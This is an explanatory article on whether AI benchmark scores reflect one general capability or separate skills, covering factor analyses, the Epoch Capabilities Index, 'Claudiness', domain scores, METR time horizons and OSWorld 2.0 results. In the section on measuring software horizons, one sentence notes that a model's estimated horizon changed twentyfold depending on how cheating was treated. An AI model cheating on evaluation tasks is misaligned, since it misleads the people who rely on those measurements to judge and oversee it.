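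The choice of models and tests explains much of the disagreement. Burnell and colleagues included both raw models and models tuned to follow instructions. The tuned models tended to do better on reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text, which lowered the correlation between those two groups of tests. Ilić and Gignac took several of their 12 tests from a single exam, MMLU, and tests with the same format are likely to correlate for that reason alone.

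The two results also conflict less than they appear to, because the three factors from 2023 were not independent. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so a more general ability could underlie them.

The number of factors also depends on the statistical rule used to choose it. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied several rules to the same scores. Parallel analysis gave one factor, while a criterion that rewards closeness of fit gave four. The size of the first factor is therefore more informative than the number of factors.

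### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI doesn't search for a general factor. It assumes one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark. D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It is high if a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and low if they range from very easy to very hard.

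Suppose α is 1 and two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 2. A model with a capability of 0 should score 50% on the first and 12% on the second. A successor with a capability of 2 should score 88% and 50%, and one with a capability of 4 should score 98% and 88%. The two increases in capability are equal, but the second adds only 10 points on the easier benchmark and 38 on the harder one.

This lets the index compare models that never took the same test. If an old model took only an easy test and a new one took only a hard test, the scores of models that took both show how much harder the second test is. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program chose the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, the team set the difficulty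 of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index is scaled differently, and Epoch AI now says it uses 41 benchmarks.

A formula that gives each model a single number for capability fits the scores quite well. It explains an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. But the same scores helped to determine each model's capability, so these percentages don't show how well the formula would predict new scores. The team acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and says it assumed one for simplicity. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

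Ho and colleagues ran a harder test by predicting METR's time horizons from models' capability. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models with both measures, then used it to predict the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The time-horizon tasks are largely agentic, so this is some evidence that agentic skill follows the general trend. However, METR's series runs from 2019 to the present, and almost any two measures of AI progress would rise together over such a long period.

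### How release dates and computing power create correlations

A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that coding and tool use each improve by one unit a year, and that each model also differs from the trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The random amounts for the two skills are unrelated, so among models released on the same day, knowing which one codes best is no help in finding the best tool user. If releases are spread evenly over w years, the dates contribute a variance of w²/12 to each skill, and the correlation between the skills is

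(w²/12) / (w²/12 + 0.25).

The correlation between the two skills comes to 0.84 over four years, 0.25 over one year and 0.08 over half a year. An analyst with four years of data would therefore be right to report a strong general factor, as would a customer who compared this season's models and reported almost no connection.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its correlation matrix. The matrix's METR results cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5. Its Fiction.liveBench results cover only models released since December 2024, so that benchmark's ranking can more easily differ from the others. The effect may also explain part of the difference between the median of 0.73 and the results from the *GLM-4.5* table, whose models are close in age.

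Computing power can have the same effect among models released at the same time, as in the earlier example where every score was a fixed multiple of the developer's budget. When Kearns adjusted scores for model size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu's summary of the thesis.

Adjusting for release date also removes some real progress, because later models have better data and training methods. A forecaster can use the shared upward trend to predict that next year's models will be better at both coding and tool use, but the trend doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same month.

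### Missing scores

Gaps in the data can distort the correlations further. Testers don't choose models at random, and they rarely run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. For its component analysis, Epoch AI left out benchmarks from before 2023 and models with fewer than eight scores. It then filled each remaining gap with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores.

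Filling in a model's missing scores from its five nearest neighbours assumes that models with similar results on some tests will have similar results on others, which is close to what the analysis is supposed to find out. Suppose two tests have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, and half the scores on the second are missing at random. If an analyst replaces each missing score with the best prediction from the first test, the correlation rises to 0.63, because the filled-in scores lie exactly on the trend line, without the scatter of real scores. Using five neighbours has a less predictable effect, and a poor match adds noise instead, so it isn't clear how much imputation changed the finding that one component accounts for about half the variation.

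The alternative is to use only models with a complete set of scores. This avoids estimating missing scores, but the sample is smaller and may not represent the models left out.

### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used complete sets of scores to study how the general factor changes over time. The full table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models, from February 2019 to December 2025, but 58% of the possible scores are missing. Only 19 models have results on all five of the main benchmarks: MMLU, the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, the coding test HumanEval, and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation in these models' scores on the five benchmarks.

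To find out how much of this is due to release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the differences from the line. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in individual benchmarks. With that trend removed, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variation. A strong general factor therefore remained among these 19 models.

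The "rise and fall" in the title comes from an analysis that splits the models into periods. This analysis omits GPQA Diamond, so it covers four benchmarks and slightly more models.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

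Krakauer's explanation is that developers once all relied on larger models and more data, which raised all scores together, and later began to specialise in areas such as long reasoning and tool use. This is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. Four models on four benchmarks are too few even for a parallel analysis, and in the samples large enough for one, no second component was distinguishable from chance. When Krakauer instead added models to the sample one at a time, the share stayed above 90%, falling from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%.

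By 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of these tests, which could also explain the later fall in correlations. When scores differ by only a few points, chance and small variations in test conditions determine much of the ranking, so correlations drop even if no developer has specialised.

Krakauer also argues that the skills trade off against one another once the general factor is accounted for. When the first component is removed, seven of the ten correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. Because the component gives the five tests almost equal weight, removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remainders must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests of equal spread, the average correlation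 between these remainders is −1/4, regardless of how the skills are related.

The correlations adjusted for date don't have this problem, and they show no sign of a boundary between reasoning and coding. The highest, 0.90, is between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which asks for short programs. The lowest, 0.47, is between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, which are both reasoning tests. These figures are imprecise because they are based on 19 models.

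### A leaderboard with agentic tests

None of Krakauer's five main benchmarks requires tools. Zhu's data, taken from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, come much closer to covering all three skills. One operator runs every model on the leaderboard in the same harness. After filtering, Zhu had 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, and 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the 12 imitate professional or agentic work: GDPval, a version of Terminal-Bench, and two successors to τ-bench. The rest include GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

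Every pair of benchmarks has a positive rank correlation, and the average is 0.79. The four work-like tests correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. The first principal component accounts for 79% of the variation.

Zhu also adjusted for release date, having fixed the hypotheses and thresholds beforehand. In a three-factor analysis, the adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. These figures aren't comparable with the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues report, which is a share of total variation. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop or a very large one. With only one entry for each underlying model, the drop was 24.1 points.

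Training compute was harder to separate from date. For the 58 configurations where it was known, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests this is because later models also tend to be larger.

Even after the adjustment for date, parallel analysis found only one factor, so the agentic tests did not form a separate one. When Zhu extracted three factors as an exploratory step, the four work-like tests all loaded most heavily on the same one. The coding tests split, with both versions of Terminal-Bench grouped with the agentic tests and SciCode grouped with GPQA Diamond. The three factors were strongly correlated, two pairs at about 0.7.

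Zhu then hid each of the four work-like benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from other information. Release timing and scale explained 46% of the variation on average, and a plain average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, though the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. Other benchmark scores therefore predict a model's agentic performance much better than its release timing and scale do. But the 11 benchmarks always included the other three work-like tests, and Zhu never hid all four at once, so it remains unknown how well reasoning and coding scores alone would predict agentic performance.

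## What a single capability score leaves out

Two models can have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and very different strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page that compares the model with its rivals, gives these figures:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Google model, November 2025 | OpenAI model, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 152 | 153 | 151 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77% | 73% | not given |
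| GPQA Diamond | 86% | 93% | not given |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest problems) | 86% | 91% | not given |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% | not given | 20% |
| Chess puzzles | 14% | not given | 48% |

The index scores differ by at most two points. Yet OpenAI's model solved about four times as many of the hardest mathematics problems as Claude Opus 4.5, and more than three times as many chess puzzles. Google's model scored higher than Claude on contest mathematics and science but lower on software repair.

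In its documentation for the ECI, Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, which is meant to measure broad ability rather than specific skills. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

### Claudiness

Some of the differences between models follow a pattern. Greg Burnham, who carried out the component analysis described earlier for Epoch AI, found it in the second component. These are that component's largest weights:

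| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning about pictures | −0.28 |
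| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham thought this looked like a model that was good at agentic tasks but bad at vision, and perhaps bad at mathematics too. A colleague immediately said it was Claude, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

The five models that score highest on Claudiness are all Anthropic's: two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The five lowest are all OpenAI's: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o. GPT-5 is far stronger than GPT-4o-mini, yet both are in the bottom five, so Claudiness is not just another measure of how good a model is.

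The squares of a component's weights add up to 1, so each squared weight gives that test's share of the component. The four agentic tests make up about 54% of Claudiness, the two visual tests 20%, and FrontierMath Tier 4 only 7%. SWE-bench Verified does not have one of the largest weights. Claudiness therefore depends mostly on agentic skill and only slightly on mathematics.

FrontierMath's negative weight on the second component means that Claude models did worse on those problems than their general level would predict. It doesn't show that training Claude to use tools made it worse at mathematics, and the models may still have been improving at both. The second component had to have some negative weights, because every weight Burnham lists for the first is positive and the method requires the two components to be unrelated.

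The statistical evidence for the second component is also weak, since the component is only about as large as random numbers might produce. When Burnham filled in missing scores for a Claude model, he may have been drawing largely on other Claude models, which would make them look more alike than they are. He takes the component seriously anyway, because it matches what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities.

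### Separate index scores for mathematics and software engineering

A more direct way to find a model's strengths is to score it separately in each domain, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how to do this. The method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general index. It then uses only the model's results within the domain and finds the capability value that brings the predicted scores closest to the actual ones.

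For example, suppose a model takes two mathematics tests and two coding tests. All four have a slope of 1, and each pair has one test with a difficulty of 0 and one with a difficulty of 2. The model scores 88% and 50% on the mathematics tests, which matches a capability of 2 under the ECI formula. It scores 73% and 27% on the coding tests, which matches a capability of 1. Fitting all four scores at once gives a capability of about 1.5, which is too low for mathematics and too high for coding.

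On the published scale, a model might have a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. It does as well at mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general score of 160, but weaker results elsewhere lower its general score. The five-point gap understates how much stronger the model is at mathematics than at other tasks, because the general score includes the mathematics results. If the general score were a plain average and mathematics made up a quarter of it, the other tests would average about 153.

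Domain scores can be noisy. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in a domain, compared with four for the general index, so one unusual result can change a domain score substantially.

They also can't show which field is advancing faster. Suppose mathematical ability M always grows twice as fast as general capability C, so that M = 2C. On a mathematics test with slope α and difficulty D, the predicted score is

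1 / (1 + exp(−α(2C − D))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2α(C − D/2))).

The general fit will therefore give the test a slope of 2α and a difficulty of D/2. When the domain version uses those values to estimate the model's mathematical capability, it returns C instead of M, because the slope already accounts for the faster growth. Epoch AI warns against using the domain scores to compare long-term progress, though they can reveal a sudden jump, or a family of models that moves from below its general level to above it.

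For cybersecurity, Epoch AI had to depart from this method because the general index includes almost no benchmarks on the subject. A model could therefore be exceptionally good at finding security flaws with little effect on its general ECI. Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refitted the index.

### Claude models in 2026

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, in most generations up to May, Claude models scored higher on software engineering than on the general index (ECI), and they tended to score lower on math. The software engineering advantage remained in the latest models, but the math gap may have been narrowing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math ECI within one point of their general ECI, while earlier models had larger gaps.

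This agrees with Claudiness only in part, because software tests measure coding as well as agentic skill.

Newer models fit the pattern less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 5 a general ECI of 159 and a software engineering score of 161, and gave Claude Fable 5 161 on both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led both rankings. Opus 5's two-point advantage in software engineering is small and Fable 5 has none, but two models are too few to show that the specialty has disappeared.

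The change in mathematics is larger. Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the only mathematics test among the benchmarks with the largest weights in Claudiness. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 solved 88%, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5 in the same harness. Fable 5 may simply be the stronger model overall, so this lead doesn't prove that it is better at mathematics than its general level predicts. But the weakness Burnham noticed in Claude models was evidently not permanent.

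A model can have a higher overall score for coding than another and still do worse on some coding tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 62 on its index for coding agents, seven points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored higher on a new version of Terminal-Bench (56% against 37%) and on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of questions about code (62% against 54%), but lower on DeepSWE, a software engineering test (68% against 72%). The four-point gap could be chance, but a customer whose work resembles DeepSWE had no reason to expect better results from the newer model.

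### A version of the index with four axes

Epoch AI chose its domains in advance. A four-axis extension of the ECI from September 2026 instead uses the scores to determine which abilities to separate. The extension is meant to compare AI models with people, which a single axis does badly. Most people do very well on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do about as well as random guessing on GPQA questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

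In the extended version, each AI model and each group of people has four abilities, A₁ to A₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and four weights, w₁ to w₄, for how much it depends on each ability. The predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve, much like the one in the ECI, with the value of

w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − D.

The curve starts at the score that guessing would produce, or 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The formula adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The earlier software-repair calculation, in which a model needed reasoning, coding and tool use together, multiplied them instead. The developers also tried multiplying the abilities, but the fitting procedure did not converge.

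They named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA science questions, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index (real freelance projects), GBAEval |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests |

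These axes don't match the three skills of reasoning, coding and agentic work. Coding has no axis of its own, and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, helps define the agentic axis. Reasoning is split across two axes, with puzzles on one and mathematics on the other, alongside factual knowledge. The legacy axis may reflect age more than skill, because its most typical benchmarks have no results for models released after mid-2024.

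The developers tested whether four axes were worth having by comparing how well versions with different numbers of axes predicted scores left out of the fitting. For each version, they added up the logarithms of the probability densities it assigned to those scores, so a higher total is better. Four axes scored about 1,000 points higher than one (standard error 33) and about 190 points higher than three (standard error 14).

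This is strong evidence that one axis is not enough for these data. But the data include people and the puzzles that people find easy, which is where a single axis fails, so part of the gain must come from them. It's unclear how much would have remained if the developers had compared AI models only with one another.

The axes are also less certain than the gain in prediction. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six for each model or group of people. With so few scores, many combinations of abilities and weights fit equally well, and repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The developers therefore added two assumptions. The first is a fixed rule that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. The second is that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the one before,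 although the scores can outweigh this. All the runs produced the same axes only when both assumptions were included.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people, and 18 older or smaller AI models, differently on the agentic axis. In the other six runs, the best models were just reaching the agentic level of skilled generalists in late August 2026, while in these four they were about to pass every group of people, including committees of experts. Both placements fit the scores equally well and match for the best AI models, so the uncertainty is mainly about how good people are at these tasks.

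### Eight factors from 44 tasks

Other researchers found twice as many dimensions without testing any people. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks, with three different prompts for each task, and applied factor analysis to the results. They found eight factors, which they named with the help of language models:

- general language understanding
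- entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- understanding long documents
- following instructions
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgement
- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

This analysis also splits reasoning tests across factors. GPQA loads on the factor for graduate-level reasoning (0.68), while the mathematics test MATH loads on the precision factor (0.49), along with a test of faithful summaries. In the four-axis version of the ECI, by contrast, GPQA and FrontierMath share an axis. None of the tasks that define the eight factors involves repairing software or using tools, so the analysis can't show whether coding and agentic skill would form factors of their own.

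Eight factors don't contradict the finding of one dominant factor, because the method requires the eight to be uncorrelated. Suppose scores on tests X and Y have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8. An analyst can describe them with a general factor that accounts for 90% of the variation and a smaller one for the difference between the tests. But two uncorrelated factors, F and G, describe the same scores equally well:

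X = 0.89F + 0.45G

Y = 0.45F + 0.89G

The general factor has not gone away in the second description. F and G have divided it between them.

When Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared nearly unchanged. But some skills merged or disappeared when they extracted only six or seven factors, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

Whether a profile is more useful than a single score depends on what it is for. Maimon and colleagues compared their results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For the 13 models in both sets, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86. The profile is more helpful to someone with a particular need, since two models with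 almost identical Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, had clearly different strengths.

The ADeLe Team, which promotes a competing method, objects to using factor analysis at all, because it can only find abilities that vary among the models. If all of them have a skill, or none do, no factor will appear for it. Factor analysis of models built before language models could use tools would therefore never have revealed an agentic factor, however important tool use later became.

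The team instead defined 18 abilities in advance, rated how much of each a question requires, and built a profile of each model from its successes and failures. It then used the profiles of 15 models to predict which questions each would answer correctly on unfamiliar tasks. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method predicted a higher chance of success on the first between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

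This doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample, but the researchers chose the 18 abilities themselves. The team also says Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. That is hard to reconcile with Claudiness, whose four largest positive weights are all on agentic tests.

### Why one factor explains so much

None of these analyses explains why a general factor exists. Burnham describes two possible explanations: a "deep" world, in which one ability underlies every skill, and a "contingent" world, in which developers have to develop each skill separately. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. After developers began training large language models to predict the next word of ordinary web text, the models soon overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

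Correlations between scores can't show which of the two worlds we are in. In the toy model near the beginning, every score was a fixed multiple of the developer's budget B, which describes the contingent world. If B stands for a model's underlying ability instead, the same formula describes the deep world. Both versions produce the same table of scores, so no analysis of that table can distinguish them.

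*A* *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests how the contingent explanation could work in practice.

One paper separates four abilities behind common benchmark scores and finds that mathematics is tied mainly to the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning mainly to the size of the model. Developers who increase both data and model size will see both skills improve, even though each has a different cause.

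The tests may also explain part of the correlation between scores. Haznitrama and colleagues found a dominant factor and interpret it as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. That overlap would make scores correlate whether or not the underlying skills improve together.

Burnham counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If every skill depended entirely on one ability, no developer could make a lopsided model. But a strong shared ability plus some smaller, separate ones would explain Claudiness just as well.

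He gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, including simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. This spending would make little sense if models could learn the same skills without that data. But the data may also improve models broadly.

Some newer evidence favours the deep world. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still treats the question as open, but reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on, because Epoch AI keeps its name secret. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 22% on these puzzles, and Epoch AI now lists a best score of 90%. Models also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a benchmark that involves writing large software packages from scratch.

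Both results show that models can apply skills beyond the exact material they trained on. But practice with other games could help with the secret game, and most of what a programmer knows carries over to a new language, so neither result shows that a single ability connects mathematics with coding or tool use.

A benchmark much further from anything in the training data would be a better test, but Burnham sees two problems, secrecy about that data and selection bias. Benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the unusual ones people hear about may be those that fit the general factor worst.

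Comparing rich and poor developers could also help distinguish the two explanations. Epoch AI raises the possibility that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, spend their limited resources on a few popular areas such as coding and neglect the rest. If skills improve together for contingent reasons, these developers' models should be furthest behind in the neglected areas, but if the reasons are deep, they should be about equally far behind everywhere.

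Researchers could also look for the underlying ability. Epoch AI suggests that it might be the length of text over which a model can keep its reasoning coherent, which would matter for long proofs, large programs and agentic tasks. If so, training that extends this length should raise scores in all three areas, even when the training material comes from only one.

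## Whether the three skills advance at the same pace

The time horizon offers a rough common scale for comparing how fast the skills advance, since a horizon of one hour has a similar meaning in mathematics and in software. It has both a level and a rate of growth. If it starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h₀ × 2^(t/d).

Two skills with the same d grow equally fast, however far apart they start. If one horizon is R times shorter than the other, it reaches the other's present level after

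d × log₂ R

months. With a doubling time of four months and a horizon 50 times shorter, that is 4 × 5.6, or about 23 months. The lag never shrinks, because the leading skill keeps advancing too. Two skills can therefore improve at the same rate while one stays almost two years behind.

A lagging skill closes such a gap slowly even if it improves faster than the leading one. If the lagging skill doubled every three months and the leading skill every four, the lagging skill would gain one doubling a year and need more than five and a half years to catch up.

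### METR's comparison of domains in 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared horizons across nine existing benchmarks. Instead of running new tests, METR combined published scores with estimates of how long the tasks take people. It used a formula of this kind:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h/t))).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. For multiple-choice tests, METR added an allowance for guessing.

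METR could estimate both h and β for benchmarks that had results for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups. For benchmarks with only an overall score, it assumed that β was 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and looked for the h that would produce that score.

At high scores, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person 30 minutes, and a model scores 90%. A slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 6.3 hours, while a slope of 1.2 gives 1.8 hours. If the next model scores 95%, its horizon is 15 hours with the first slope and 2.7 hours with the second. The wrong slope therefore distorts the growth rate as well as the horizon, because the same two scores imply 1.2 doublings with the first slope and 0.6 with the second.

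When METR assumed a slope of 0.6 on LiveCodeBench, horizons seemed to grow faster than they really did, because the real slope there is much higher. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of models answering without a chain of thought, found a median slope of 1.03 on its own tasks, so 0.6 does not hold for all tasks.

With those reservations, METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, contest mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use (operating programs and websites through the screen) were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains.

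Doubling times described as "similar" can produce very different growth over a year. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. The horizon for practice AIME problems doubled about every three months, which is 16-fold growth in a year, and the horizon for software doubled every four months, which is eightfold growth. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy, so the study is better evidence that all these skills were growing exponentially than that they were growing equally fast.

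The estimates of how long humans take on each task are one source of noise. For the practice AIME, a METR researcher assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For MATH, another mathematics test, he timed himself on a sample of questions. The choice of benchmarks may also favour fast progress, because their tasks are cheap to run and score and therefore easy to train on. METR adds that people may tend to build benchmarks in domains where they expect models to improve soon.

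Horizons also depend on what people find hard. Epoch AI cites an analysis suggesting that chess AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. Part of the gap between software and computer-use horizons may likewise exist because people find it easy to click through a website. For some tasks, a horizon makes little sense. METR found, for example, that questions about long videos were barely harder for models than questions about short ones.

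### Progress in computer use since 2025

The original OSWorld, which METR used in its comparison, has become too easy to measure the gap. Its median task takes a person about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, replaces its tasks with 108 that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim, which involves reading the instructions, gathering evidence from emails and bank records, responding to a message that arrives while it is working, and asking the user about an inconsistency.

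Each task in the test has about 27 checkpoints. The full completion score counts only tasks on which the agent passes all of them, while the partial score gives credit for the share passed. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would fully complete only 44% of tasks. Full completion could be anywhere between zero and the partial score.

In June 2026, the best result in XLANG Lab's own tests was 20.6% full completion, by Claude Opus 4.8, with a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model, but this is a partial score, so the difference between 20.6% and 72.6% says almost nothing about progress. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a public tracker, lists these results as of late November:

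| System | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai (Simular AI) | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

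Sai passed more checkpoints than Claude Opus 5 but finished fewer tasks, so the choice of score can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts full completion, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score. The results also come from two releases of the benchmark, which differ in tasks and grading. Computer use is clearly improving, but these results are too mixed to estimate a doubling time from.

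Results on OSWorld 2.0 allow a rough check on the two-year lag. METR's figures imply that the computer-use horizon was about two minutes in March 2025, when the software horizon was about 100 minutes. If the lag is 23 months, computer use should reach 100 minutes around February 2027. OSWorld 2.0's median task is about that long, so the best systems should then complete about half of the test. Full completion was at 32% in late 2026, or 42% on Anthropic's modified version, so reaching half by February looks possible.

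But the results for tasks of different lengths suggest slower progress. In XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. With METR's slope of 0.6, a success rate of 22% on half-hour tasks implies a horizon of about seven minutes. Both models came out in April 2026, so the horizon would have grown from two minutes to seven in 13 months, about half the expected rate. Neither calculation is reliable, since OSWorld 2.0 counts a task as complete only if every checkpoint is right, and its tasks may be harder than tasks of the same length in the older test. It therefore remains unclear whether computer use has kept pace with software.

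The obstacles to computer use have changed. METR cites an estimate from OSWorld's developers that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents can mostly operate the controls, but they forget constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, guess instead of asking, and skip checks of their own work. GPT-5.5 also spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, which avoided much of the clicking. Better coding could therefore raise a model's computer-use score even if the model got no better at using a screen.

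### How well the doubling time for software is known

Software is the best-measured domain, but its doubling time still depends on the period and the tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
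| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two estimates of the doubling time since 2019 agree partly because METR used the old results for the earliest models in both. For the period since 2023, the estimated doubling time is about a fifth shorter with the new tasks, even though the domain was the same and most of the models were too. A difference of that size between mathematics and software could therefore come from the choice of tasks. METR's set also includes machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so its single trend could mask different rates of progress in each field.

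The newest models' time horizons are the hardest to estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. METR's January task set included 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon changed more than twentyfold depending only on how cheating was treated.

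*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time is between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

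### Horizons without a chain of thought

The pace also depends on what models are allowed to do before they answer. *Think Fast* found that time horizons without a chain of thought doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's agentic software tasks, where models can reason at length and use tools. The two sets of tasks differ, and the study found signs that growth rates vary by domain, so not all of the difference comes from the lack of a chain of thought.

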